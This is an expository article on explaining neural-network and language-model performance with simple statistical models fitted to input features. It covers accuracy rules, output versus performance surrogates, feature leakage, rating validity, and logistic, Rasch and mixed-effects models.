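# Explaining a neural network's performance with simple models fitted to properties of its inputs

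## What does it mean to explain a network's performance with a simple model?

Explaining a neural network's performance with a simple model means using the model to account for why the network does well on some inputs and badly on others. A researcher describes each input by a few properties that a person can understand, such as its length or the number of steps in its solution, and fits a small statistical model to predict the network's performance from those properties. This requires the network's results on a set of inputs, but no information about its internals.

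Take a language model, a network trained to continue text, that answers some arithmetic questions correctly and fails others. Someone counts the steps each question requires and finds that failures rise with the count. There is a plain reason to expect this. If every step succeeds independently with the same probability, and one slip spoils the answer, then accuracy falls exponentially with the number of steps. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) gives the rule, as a hypothesis about an idealised reasoning model, in this form:

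A(x) = exp(−λ κ(x))

Here A(x) is the accuracy on question x, κ(x) is the number of unit steps the question needs, and λ is a constant specific to the network. If the network has a 98% chance of getting each step right, λ is about 0.02, and the rule predicts 90% accuracy on five-step questions, 67% on twenty-step questions and 36% on fifty-step questions.

Measured results follow the same pattern, but less neatly. *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school word problems in Bangla, groups its problems by the number of digits in their longest number, a rough stand-in for the amount of calculation. Every network tested did worse as the digits increased. Three scored above 80% on problems with at most two digits, while on five-digit problems the best reached about 75% and GPT-4 reached 58%. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) also argues that small errors compound, and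 finds that failures increase with the depth of a logic problem. But the networks also did worse when the variables in a logic problem had random 20-character names instead of single letters, which adds no logical steps. A model based only on the number of steps would miss this effect, so most studies use several properties at once.

### The parts of such an explanation

The *subject network* is the network whose performance the simple model is meant to explain. An *instance* is one input on which the network is scored, such as a question or an image. The *score* can be right or wrong, a success rate over repeated runs, or the size of an error. A *feature* is a measurable property of an instance that is fixed before the subject network answers. The number of steps in a question is a feature, but the length of the network's answer is not, however well it might predict the score, because it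 isn't known until the network has run.

A *performance surrogate* is a simple model g that predicts the score from the features:

g(features) ≈ expected score

For a right-or-wrong score, the expected score is the probability of success. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) defines predictors this way, as functions that take the features of an instance and estimate the probability that the network succeeds. The score is called "expected" because a network may get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next, and because different questions can share the same features. For example, a step-counting rule makes the same prediction for any two twelve-step questions, even if they differ in other ways.

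A researcher fits g on one part of the scored instances, choosing the version whose predictions are closest to the recorded scores. The rest, the held-out data, is not used for fitting, so g's error on it estimates its error on new instances of the same kind.

An old example from education shows what goes wrong without the second part. *Predicting the Relative Difficulty of Verbal Arithmetic Problems* revisits a 1969 regression that used six variables to predict how often pupils solved each of 68 word problems. That regression had an R² of 0.45, meaning its predictions accounted for 45% of the variance in the (transformed) success rates. The newer analysis dropped three badly fitting problems, added variables until there were eighteen, and reached an R² of 0.73. But this R² was calculated on the same 65 problems used to fit the weights, where adding a variable can never lower it. It is unknown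 how much of the gain would have carried over to new problems.

### Predicting the answers or predicting the score

In much of the interpretability literature, "surrogate" means something else. In *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall (2018) uses the word for a simple model fitted to a complex model's outputs. A clearer name for this is an *output surrogate*. It predicts the network's answers but not whether they are right.

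The classic example is TREPAN, an algorithm from the mid-1990s that turns a trained network into a decision tree, a flow chart of simple tests on the input. Craven and Shavlik presented it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN has the network label all the training examples, then grows a tree to reproduce those labels, without using the correct ones. Where examples run short in the lower branches, it generates new ones and has the network label them too. On a heart-disease data set with 303 cases, the tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases. Craven and Shavlik call this agreement fidelity and distinguish it from accuracy, which is agreement with the true diagnosis. Accuracy was 84.5% for the network and 81.8% for the tree.

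A faithful tree reproduces the network's mistakes along with its correct answers, and nothing in the tree marks which are which. Anyone who knows the correct diagnosis can check, but a new patient's true diagnosis isn't known yet. A performance surrogate for the same network could use the same thirteen features and even the same kind of tree, but it would predict whether the network was right about each patient. It might show, for example, that the errors cluster among the youngest patients.

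How far apart the two things can lie is the subject of a short paper by Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?* One of its tests uses data on medical insurance costs and compares a small neural network with two linear models. The first linear model learns from the true costs. The second is an output surrogate and learns from the network's predictions. Eshbaugh measures fidelity as an R² between the network's output f(x) and the surrogate's output g(x):

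λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

(This λ is unrelated to the λ in the accuracy rule above.) The surrogate's fidelity was 0.92, which most people would call a close match, but its R² on the true costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network.

| Linear model | Target | Result on the insurance data |
|---|---|---|
| Direct model | True costs | R² of 0.78 on the true costs |
| Output surrogate | The network's predicted costs | R² of 0.92 on the network's predictions, 0.67 on the true costs |
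| Performance surrogate | Size of the network's error for each person | Eshbaugh did not fit one |

The direct model helps interpret the 0.67. It scores 0.09 below the network, which is roughly the loss from using a linear model at all. The remaining 0.11 comes from fitting the surrogate to the network's predictions instead of the costs. This loss is large even though the surrogate misses only 8% of the variance in the predictions, because the network's own error is just 13% of the variance in the costs. The insurance figures come from one small network, with no measure of how they vary across repeated training runs, so their exact sizes deserve little weight.

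Eshbaugh's second data set covers Californian house prices. The network learned from districts in the middle 80% of the income range, and Eshbaugh then tested it on the top tenth as well. The network's typical error rose from 0.519 in the middle range to 0.927 in the top tenth, but the fidelity of the linear surrogate was about 0.65 in both. This is to be expected, since fidelity is calculated without the true prices. In the top tenth, the surrogate even predicted prices better than the network did. A performance surrogate with income among its features would have been fitted to that rise in error, provided that the fitting data included the network's scores on districts in the top tenth.

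### Where the idea comes from

The approach was first applied to people, before it was used on neural networks. In 1973 the psychologist Gerhard Fischer published a model of test difficulty. He later wrote in *The Linear Logistic Test Model* (1995) that it originated in the idea that the difficulty of a test item depends on the difficulty of the mental operations it involves. Computer scientists developed a similar approach for solvers in the early 2000s. *Learning the Empirical Hardness of Optimization Problems* (Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham, 2002) used regression on 25 features of the bids in an auction to predict how long a commercial optimisation program would need to find the winning bids. The aim was mainly to understand why problems of equal size could differ so much in running time. *Predicting Success in Machine Translation* (Birch, Osborne and Koehn, 2008) explained differences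 in translation quality by properties of the languages. *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) introduced the modern form for AI systems in general, called an "assessor", and proposed that every deployed AI system should come with one. An assessor estimates the probability of each possible result from a profile of the system and a description of the problem. It learns from test results that would otherwise be combined into a single average.

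In the translation study, three factors account for 75% of the variation in performance: the amount of reordering between the two languages, the complexity of word forms in the target language (measured by vocabulary size) and the historical relatedness of the pair. This figure correctly describes the regression's fit, with an R² of 0.750, or 0.68 without Finnish, which is an outlier on all three factors. But it supports less than "account for" suggests. Each data point is the average quality score for one language pair, so the regression can explain why Finnish is a harder target than Spanish, but not which sentences are translated badly. The 110 pairs come from only eleven languages, and Birch and colleagues computed the R² on the same pairs they used to fit the regression. The factors' individual R² values of 0.388, 0.384 and 0.366 add up to more than 1, so the factors overlap heavily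 and nobody can divide the 75% among them. The translation system also used a stored table of phrases, not a neural network.

### Two aims

People build performance surrogates both to predict performance and to understand it, and *Empirical Hardness Models*, by Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham, treats these as separate goals. An accurate prediction is enough to choose the fastest solver for a given problem, but finding out what makes a problem hard requires further analysis of the fitted model.

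Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate the value of prediction alone with two self-driving systems. One detects every pedestrian by day but predictably fails at night. The other is better on average but fails at random. The first is safer because the driver knows when to take over. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether people can understand what the prediction is based on. The rules of their benchmark reflect this by letting a predictor use the network's internal activations, though not its answer. These activations are long lists of numbers from which a human reader can't learn why a question is hard.

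In one case from the auction study, the two aims conflicted. On problems of varying size, a linear regression on about 30 features predicted the running time to within a factor of ten for 64% of the test problems. A quadratic regression, which adds squares and products of the features, did so for 93%, but it had 423 terms. Leyton-Brown and colleagues analysed both, reasoning that the less accurate linear model can sometimes give a simpler intuition.

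A surrogate can also predict poorly and still be informative. In *Developing learning progress monitoring tests using difficulty-generating item characteristics*, Anderson, Sommerhoff and colleagues (2022) applied Fischer's model to primary-school addition and subtraction. They took three features from research on how children calculate: whether the item is an addition or a subtraction, whether the calculation crosses a ten, and how many digits the second number has. All three were significant predictors of difficulty, and together they explained 20% of its variance. This is decent evidence that crossing a ten matters to pupils, though it doesn't establish whether doing so causes their errors. The model is a poor guide to which of two particular items a class will find harder.

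## What is measured, and how are inputs turned into features?

Before fitting anything, a researcher builds a table with one row per instance. One column holds the score and the others hold the features. For three arithmetic questions it might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Question | Words | Operations in the worked solution | Rated need for outside knowledge (0–5) | Correct runs out of five |
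|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 61 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 38 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

A better surrogate model won't correct scores that mostly reflect chance, or a feature that measures something other than what its name describes.

### The score

The simplest score is a single right-or-wrong result, which takes little compute but can vary between runs because a language model picks its words partly at random. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. For the median model, about a quarter of the variance in single-run results came from random variation between runs, and averaging five runs cut that share to 6.4%. The models ran at a low randomness setting, and the benchmark (the fixed set of test problems)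 had few problems of medium difficulty. Both reduce random variation, so results on other benchmarks may well vary more.

Zhou and colleagues needed only two or three runs per problem to estimate how much luck affected results across the whole benchmark. Estimating one question's success rate precisely takes more. If the true rate is 50%, five runs give an estimate with a standard error of 22 percentage points, and thirty runs reduce it to 9. *RevengeBench* (2026), which itself used five runs, cites a reproducibility study that recommends about thirty. Fitting a surrogate doesn't require an exact rate for every question, though, because the surrogate learns from the pattern across questions. If the total number of runs is fixed, using more questions with fewer runs each will often produce a better surrogate, unless new questions take a lot of work to write.

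A score can also cover several wordings of one question. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, studied 369,837 queries from 13 question-answering datasets. GPT-4o answered six paraphrases of each query, and the query counted as safe if no answer was wrong, borderline if one to three were wrong, and risky if four or more were. They decided whether an answer was wrong by applying a cut-off of 0.5 to a weighted sum, in which a language-model judge's yes-or-no verdict had a weight of 0.6 and two measures of textual overlap shared the other 0.4. The judge's verdict alone determines every case, since 0.6 is above the cut-off and 0.4 is below it. A surrogate fitted to these labels therefore explains what the judge marks as wrong, including the judge's mistakes.

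### Choosing an error measure

When the network predicts a quantity, such as a price, the score is the size of its error, which can be measured in more than one way. One can fit the surrogate directly to the measure one cares about, or fit it to a different measure and convert its predictions afterwards. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) tests which is better.

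The study used twenty tabular datasets, ten with a numerical target and ten with two classes. On each dataset, the researchers trained 255 variants of decision trees and tree ensembles, but no neural networks, and recorded every variant's error on every test instance. The assessor predicted this error from the instance's features and a description of the variant. One assessor learned the target measure directly. Another learned a proxy measure, which a formula then converted into the target measure. The researchers compared how well each assessor ranked new instances from small error to large. A dataset counted +1 if the proxy was significantly better, −1 if it was significantly worse and 0 for a tie, so totals over ten datasets could range from −10 to +10.

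For an error e, the measures included the absolute error |e|, the squared error e² and a logistic error:

L(e) = 2 / (1 + exp(−B|e|)) − 1, where B = ln 3 / (mean of |e|)

An error of average size gives a logistic error of 0.5, one twice as large gives 0.8, and one ten times as large gives almost exactly 1. The largest of these therefore counts about as much as two average errors, whereas in squared error it would count as much as a hundred.

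Training an assessor to predict the logistic error and then converting its predictions to the target error worked better than training it to predict the target directly. With gradient-boosted trees as the assessor, the total was +3 when the target was absolute error and +8 when it was squared error. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that outliers are the reason. When errors are squared, a few very large ones, often due to chance, dominate the rest, and an assessor can learn little from them.

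Keeping the sign of the error did much worse, although a signed error contains more information. Learning the signed squared error in order to predict the plain squared error scored −9. If the network is 10 too high on half the instances of some kind and 10 too low on the other half, the signed errors average 0. The assessor therefore predicts 0, which converts to a squared error of 0, when the true value is 100.

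The classification datasets gave a similar result to the logistic one. Their scores depended on the probability that the subject model gave to the correct class. Learning the logarithm of that probability and converting it to the target score worked better on eight of ten datasets for the quadratic score and on nine for the spherical score, which are two other ways of grading a probability forecast.

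The pattern held for four kinds of assessor, but the gains in rank correlation from the logistic error were smaller than they appear from the totals. An assessor that ranks errors well can still get their size wrong. The average of squared errors is larger than the square of the average error, so squaring a predicted error tends to underestimate the squared error. The expected size of an error therefore needs a separate check.

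### Features computed from the text

Software can count words, measure the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree or look up how rare its words are. This takes almost no computation and gives the same value every time, but it misses anything that can't be determined from the wording. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, cite an earlier study of 12,038 medical licensing questions in which no single feature correlated above about 0.11 with how hard examinees found the question. For language models, *Granuscore* (2026) reports that accuracy was generally lower on question-answering datasets with rarer words. Length and grammatical depth were less consistently related to accuracy.

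Computed features can also act as proxies for task type. In Watson and colleagues' data, longer queries were less risky overall, with a rank correlation of −0.27 between length and risk. But risk rose sharply with length among open-ended questions, and stayed low at all lengths when the answer had to come from a given passage. The overall correlation probably reflects which tasks have long queries. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) compared the questions that 24 models got right and wrong. Ignoring task type, the questions they got wrong were significantly longer, typically by one to three words. But average length ranged from 14 words in one task to 55 in another, so length may have done little more than indicate which task a question came from.

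### Features taken from a reference solution

The number of operations in a worked solution reflects the work needed to answer a question more closely than the question's word count does. Studies of maths word problems often use both. Counting operations requires a worked solution for every question, in a consistent format, because one author may write three steps where another writes one. The network may also use a different method from the worked solution. For example, adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions, while using the formula n(n + 1)/2 takes three operations.

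These features require a worked solution, so they can explain results after a test but can't forecast performance on a new question, which doesn't come with one. A high R² from these features is therefore no evidence that the surrogate could warn a user in advance that the network may fail.

One way around this is to estimate the count from the question alone. *Not All Queries Need Deep Thought* (2026) includes a prompt for this, in which a language model must give the minimum number of reasoning steps as a single integer without solving the problem. If the surrogate will later run on such estimates, the researcher should fit it on estimates too, because a surrogate fitted on exact counts would give the estimates too much weight. In other cases, a property of the question can replace one measured on the answer. *Granuscore* measures how fine-grained a text is. Its score for the reference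 answers tracks accuracy, but its score for the questions shows a similar trend and is available beforehand.

### Features rated by people or a language model

Some properties can't be counted, such as whether a question needs specialist knowledge or contains a misleading cue, so researchers ask a rater to judge them against a rubric. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that human ratings are expensive at scale and reflect what people find hard. *RIDE* (2025) compared difficulty levels from a standard designed for human maths competitors with the error rate of 35 language models on 2,000 questions, and found a rank correlation of only 0.34. Even when an overall difficulty rating predicts performance well, it explains little, because it doesn't identify what makes the questions hard. Ratings of specific demands are more useful, and one recent scheme has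 a language model rate each instance on 18 of them.

Language models are cheap raters, but their accuracy is moderate. Xiong and colleagues had twelve models estimate the difficulty of questions from two medical examinations, as a percentile from 0 to 100, and compared the estimates with real examinees' results. The best rater, Claude Opus 5, reached rank correlations of 0.44 and 0.49. Some models rated nearly every question as easy. GPT-5.6 Sol put the average question of one exam at the 12th percentile, when it should be near the 50th. Claude Opus 5 then wrote a rubric based on other questions whose real difficulty it was given. With the rubric, the raters used more of the scale, but all five commercial models ranked the questions slightly less accurately.

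The bias can also go the other way. In *QuantumBench* (2025), a language model rated quantum-physics questions as harder than human experts did, possibly because of their long descriptions and many equations. If every rating is too high or too low by the same amount, the constant term in a regression absorbs the error and the estimated effects don't change. But if the error grows with the length of the question, the coefficient of the rated feature will include part of the effect of length.

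### Repeatable ratings can still be invalid

A rating is repeatable if a second run gives the same value, and valid if it measures what its name claims. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, show how far apart the two can be. They had a language model read submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation and score each writer's concern about safety, concern about rights and support for explainability from 0 to 5. Five runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations of 0.994 to 0.996. (This statistic is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between documents and not between runs.)

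For 348 of the submissions, the same stakeholders had also answered survey questions on the same three topics. The correlation between the model's scores and the survey answers was 0.029 for safety, 0.097 for explainability and 0.176 for rights. The model's score for rights correlated almost as strongly with the survey answer on explainability as with the one on rights. The scores and answers differ partly because the prompt asked whether the text talks about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the survey answers as the truth, since people may answer strategically. They found that the two instruments measure different things, which five identical runs did not reveal. A rubric for test questions can go wrong in the same way if it asks whether a question mentions several quantities when the researcher wants to know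 whether the solution needs them.

Repeating one prompt on one model also doesn't show how much the results depend on the choice of prompt and model. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked language models which of two business descriptions was more likely to succeed. Changing the role in the prompt from the startup's founder to an environmental activist shifted the result by 85 percentage points. Of six models, five chose the first description in at least 75% of runs, and the sixth chose the second in 85%. These results come from a single pair of texts, so the effects may differ in size for other texts, but they are a good reason to have a second model rate at least a sample.

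Agreement with human raters is better evidence, but *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) argues that it too establishes only reliability. In one of Pita's examples, ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their judgments correlated more with each other (0.21 to 0.35) than with whether the couple exchanged contact details (about 0.12). Both had treated negative words as a sign of rejection, but in these transcripts they weren't. Pita proposes splitting the property into components, requiring a quoted passage as evidence for each, and combining them by a stated rule.

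Validity is in doubt for two features in Watson and colleagues' table. A language model's rating of "clause complexity" is associated with higher risk (a coefficient of +0.568), while the number of clauses counted by software is associated with lower risk (−0.262). The raw correlations also have opposite signs, so the two features can't be measuring the same property, and the regression can't show which one measures clause complexity. Some features can be checked directly. For example, when a program generates logic puzzles of known reasoning depth, a researcher can compare a rating of reasoning depth with the true value.

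### Leakage

Leakage happens when a feature contains information that makes the surrogate fit well for the wrong reason, most simply when the feature reveals the correct label. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) examines a benchmark that pairs accurate answers with hallucinated ones, which tend to be much longer. Six surface features told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.971, without the question. (AUROC is the probability of ranking a random case of one class above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is chance.) A network that called every answer accurate would be right on exactly the accurate ones, so the same six features would predict whether it was right with an AUROC of 0.971. The surrogate would seem to explain very well what the network finds hard, but its fit would only reflect how the benchmark was built.

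Features meant to describe the input can also end up measuring the network's own output. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) counts the steps in the models' written reasoning on coding tasks. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-R1 tended to succeed with fewer steps and a Gemini model with more. A step count, like the length of an answer, describes the model's attempt rather than the question, so it doesn't belong among the features.

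A less obvious version arises when the network being explained rates its own questions. In Watson and colleagues' study, GPT-4o both answered the queries and rated their features. The strongest predictor was "answerability", with a coefficient of −1.106. If GPT-4o is more likely to rate a question as answerable when it can answer it correctly, this feature partly measures GPT-4o's own confidence. Ratings from an unrelated model would help test that.

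Features can also reveal which benchmark a question came from. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) studied routers, which choose a language model to answer each prompt. One simple router finds the 100 most similar past prompts and picks the model that did best on them. In two collections of benchmarks, 95.5% and 97.3% of those similar prompts came from the same benchmark as the new one. When that benchmark was removed from the training data, the router did no better than always using the best single model (0.6615 against 0.6618 on one collection and 0.7529 against 0.7575 on the other, measured as accuracy minus a penalty for cost). *LLMRouterBench* (2026) also suggests that much of the gain from routing may come from distinguishing broad domains such as maths and code. The first study used long numerical summaries of the text as features, but a readable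 feature such as the number of answer options can identify a benchmark just as well.

Finally, the same instance can end up in both the fitting data and the held-out data. Each instance in Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' tables appears in 255 rows, one per subject model, so they split the data by instance rather than by row. Paraphrases of one question, or questions from one template, also need to be kept on the same side of the split.

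### A checklist for the table

- Record the number of runs behind each score, the randomness setting, and who or what graded the answers.
- If the score is an error size, try a second error measure and compare the rankings on held-out instances.
- Mark each feature as available from the question alone, only from the answer key, or only after the network has run. Delete the last group, and drop the answer-key features from any surrogate meant for forecasting.
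- Use a rater other than the subject network, and save the rubric, the prompt and the model version.
- Have a second model rate a sample, then compare the ratings with something outside the rating process, such as a depth known by construction.
- Keep all versions of an instance on the same side of the split.
- Keep the benchmark's name in a separate column, and check whether the features predict anything within a single benchmark.

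## Which simple model should be fitted, and what does each assume?

A surrogate can only represent patterns that its form allows. Suppose a network easily handles questions of up to five steps but fails on almost all longer ones. A straight line fitted to its scores will show a steady loss per step because it can't represent a sudden drop. A decision tree can represent the drop, but it needs many splits to approximate a smooth decline. Neither model suits every dataset, so choosing between them requires knowing what each assumes.

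### Linear regression

Linear regression suits scores on a continuous scale, such as the size of an error. It predicts the score from a weighted sum of the features:

expected score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a feature and each b is a coefficient. Fitting picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and recorded scores. The coefficient b₁ is the change in the expected score when x₁ rises by one and the other features stay the same. The model assumes this change is the same whether x₁ goes from 1 to 2 or from 11 to 12, and whatever values the other features have.

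That assumption can lead to impossible predictions for success rates, which can't go below 0 or above 1. For example, a fitted line of 0.95 − 0.08 × steps gives plausible predictions up to about ten steps, but at twelve it predicts a success rate of −0.01.

A transformation can sometimes turn a curve into a straight line, which linear regression can fit. Taking logarithms of the accuracy rule A(x) = exp(−λκ(x)) gives log A(x) = −λκ(x), a straight line in κ(x) with slope −λ. A researcher could estimate λ by grouping questions with the same number of steps and regressing the logarithm of each group's accuracy on the step count. This doesn't work on single right-or-wrong results, because a wrong answer has an accuracy of 0 and the logarithm of 0 is undefined.

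### Logistic regression

For right-or-wrong scores, the usual choice is logistic regression. It applies the weighted sum to the log-odds of success. The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of success, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

If z is the sum on the right, then p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, places this model in the wider family of generalised linear models. Each combines a weighted sum of features, a link function that puts the predictions on the right scale, and a probability distribution for the scores.

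Take an invented surrogate with two features, the number of steps and whether the question needs an outside fact (1 if it does, 0 if not):

log-odds of success = 2.0 − 0.5 × steps − 1.0 × (needs an outside fact)

A two-step question that needs no outside fact has log-odds of 1.0, so its probability of success is 0.73. A four-step question that needs an outside fact has log-odds of −1.0 and a probability of 0.27.

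| Steps | No outside fact | Outside fact needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Each extra step multiplies the odds by exp(−0.5), or 0.61, and needing an outside fact multiplies them by 0.37. Needing an outside fact therefore lowers the odds as much as two extra steps do. The effect on the probability depends on how high it already is. When no outside fact is needed, going from two steps to four lowers the probability by 23 percentage points, but going from eight to ten lowers it by only 7, because it is already low at eight steps.

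Fitting chooses the coefficients that make the recorded results most probable. A question the network answered correctly in k of n runs adds k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p) to the log-likelihood being maximised, where p is the simple model's predicted probability of a correct answer. The same method therefore covers single results (n = 1) and repeated runs.

The logistic model also assumes an S-shaped curve. Under the exponential accuracy rule, accuracy falls fastest over the first few steps, while a logistic curve can start almost flat. At high step counts, both fall by a nearly constant factor per step, so distinguishing them requires questions with few steps.

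### Fischer's model of item difficulty

Fischer's linear logistic test model leads to the same formula from a theory of human test-taking. It builds on the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between a person's ability θ and an item's difficulty β:

log-odds that person v solves item i = θᵥ − βᵢ

The Rasch model estimates a separate difficulty for every item and doesn't explain any of them. Fischer replaced the free difficulties with a weighted sum:

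βᵢ = qᵢ₁η₁ + qᵢ₂η₂ + … + qᵢₚηₚ + c

*Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R* (Baghaei and Kubinger, 2015) defines qᵢⱼ as the number of times item i requires operation j, and ηⱼ as the difficulty that operation j contributes. The constant c only fixes where the scale starts. Experts fill in the q values before the analysis, so these values correspond to the feature columns of a surrogate's table.

Substituting the second formula into the first gives log-odds of (θ − c) − (qᵢ₁η₁ + … + qᵢₚηₚ). With only one test-taker, θ − c is a single number, so the formula is an ordinary logistic regression with that number as its constant term. In the example above, θ − c is 2.0, a step adds 0.5 to the difficulty and an outside fact adds 1.0. The regression coefficients have the opposite signs to Fischer's weights because they measure effects on success rather than difficulty.

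When several networks are tested, each gets its own θ, but all share the same η values. A network whose ability is one unit higher has a 0.50 chance on the four-step question with an outside fact, instead of 0.27, but each extra step still lowers its log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5. The model assumes that networks differ in overall ability but that each property adds the same difficulty for all of them. This is doubtful if one network is good at recalling facts and another at long calculations. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes the assumption by representing networks and questions as points in a shared space. A network then does better on questions close to it than its overall ability would suggest. The positions are estimated from the pattern of right and wrong answers, so someone still has to work out what they mean.

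Fischer first applied the model in 1973, to a calculus test with 29 items and eight operations, such as the product rule and differentiating sin(x). According to Baghaei and Kubinger, six of the eight operations contributed significantly to difficulty. The item difficulties calculated from the operations had a correlation of 0.87 with the freely estimated ones, so they explained about three quarters of the variance. That is a good result for so few features, although the weights were fitted to the same items.

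### The missing error term

Fischer's formula has no error term, so it assumes that the features completely determine an item's difficulty, which is almost never true. In *Exploring the Influence of Item Characteristics in a Spatial Reasoning Task*, a statistical test clearly rejected Fischer's model in favour of the Rasch model, even though the two models' difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.94. Rejection by this test is therefore weak evidence against a set of features.

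A more serious problem is that the model overstates how precisely it knows the weights. Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, analysed how 570 people answered number-series puzzles built from five known rules. Fischer's model found all five rules significant. The researchers then added an error term εᵢ for each item:

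βᵢ = qᵢ₁η₁ + … + qᵢₚηₚ + εᵢ

The new model fitted far better, and one of the five rules was no longer significant. The rules explained 69% of the variance in item difficulty, but the earlier model had no error term and so assumed that they explained all of it.

A Taiwanese study of fraction problems, which Baghaei and Kubinger also describe, probably shows the same thing. All six operations mattered in Fischer's model, fitted to answers from 2,612 pupils, but only four mattered in an ordinary regression of the items' difficulties on the operations. The researchers attributed the difference to the small number of items in the regression. But a feature such as "requires computation" varies between items, not between pupils, so the number of items limits the evidence, and the regression's more cautious answer seems better.

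The same mistake is easy to make with networks. Running one network five times on 100 questions gives 500 results, but still only 100 questions from which to learn what makes a question hard. A plain logistic regression on the 500 rows treats them as independent, so it makes the coefficients look more certain than they are.

### Mixed-effects models

Mixed-effects models solve this by giving each question its own deviation, as Loe and colleagues did. For several networks, a typical version is:

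log-odds that network m solves question i = θₘ + b₁xᵢ₁ + … + bₖxᵢₖ + uᵢ, where uᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here uᵢ is how much easier question i is than its features predict. Statisticians call the b coefficients fixed effects and the u values random effects. The model assumes the u values all come from the same bell curve, and it estimates the curve's spread, σ, from the data. It pulls uᵢ towards zero for questions with few runs, because a few results are weak evidence that a question is unusual. A small σ means the features explain most of the differences in difficulty.

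The random effects help predict results on past questions but not on new ones, whose uᵢ is unknown. Setting uᵢ to zero for a new question would make the forecast too confident. If σ is 2 and the features give log-odds of 1.0, a question with uᵢ = 0 has a 0.73 chance of success, but the average over all questions with those features is about 0.65. For the same reason, coefficients from a mixed-effects model tend to be larger than those from a plain logistic regression on the same data, so the two aren't directly comparable.

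Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, use a linear version for continuous scores. It tests whether the difference between two networks depends on a feature of the input:

score = β + β_d·d + (β_c + β_cd·d)·C + b_s + ε

The variable d is the feature, such as how easy a text is to read. C is 1 for the new network and 0 for the old one, b_s is the random effect of text s, and ε is the remaining error. The important coefficient is β_cd, which is how much the new network's advantage changes for each unit of d.

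As an example, Hagmann and colleagues compare two ways of training a network to summarise news articles, scoring each summary by its overlap in word pairs with a reference summary. With the best version of each network, the new method's advantage was larger on texts that were easy to read and used common words, which made up less than a quarter of the data. A single average wouldn't show this difference. When they included every training setting of the new method, its average fell below the old network's (19.0 against 21.3). An explanation of performance therefore applies to a particular trained network and may not hold for the method in general.

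Differences between texts accounted for 62.7% of the variance in the new method's scores, one training setting for 8.3%, and the random seed for 0.5%. Most of the rest was unexplained. Features of the text alone could therefore have explained at most 62.7%, unless they interacted with the training settings.

Luettgau and colleagues fit a logistic version to 11,650 results they collected from four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents at three levels of difficulty. They model the log-odds of success as a sum of terms for the language model, the difficulty level, the individual task, and reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. The effort coefficient could differ by model and difficulty level. It was positive for o3-mini at all three levels, but for o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

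On most tasks, a model either passed every run or failed every run. Ordinary logistic regression fits such data badly, because it expects a question with a predicted rate of 0.5 to succeed in about half its runs. Luettgau and colleagues therefore let each task's true success rate vary around the prediction p:

true rate ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

When φ is small, most of the true rates lie near 0 or 1, although their average is still p. This model, called beta-binomial, fitted better than a version without the extra variation. It also fitted better than a model that left out reasoning effort, which the researchers treat as evidence that effort matters. But that simpler model also lacked the extra variation, so we can't tell from this comparison which change improved the fit. The effort coefficients are better evidence.

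These models take more work to set up, and the Bayesian form used here requires the researcher to state in advance which coefficient values are plausible. They are most useful when runs are expensive and data are scarce. A later comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that these models' estimates of the reasoning effect were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of results.

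### When effects don't add up

All the models so far add the effects of the features, so ease in one respect can offset difficulty in another. Real tasks don't always allow this. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe an imaginary system with ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 that faces a task with demand levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure, because the second ability is too low. An additive model with equal weights that used the difference between the totals, 9 and 5, as the log-odds of success would predict success with a probability of 0.98.

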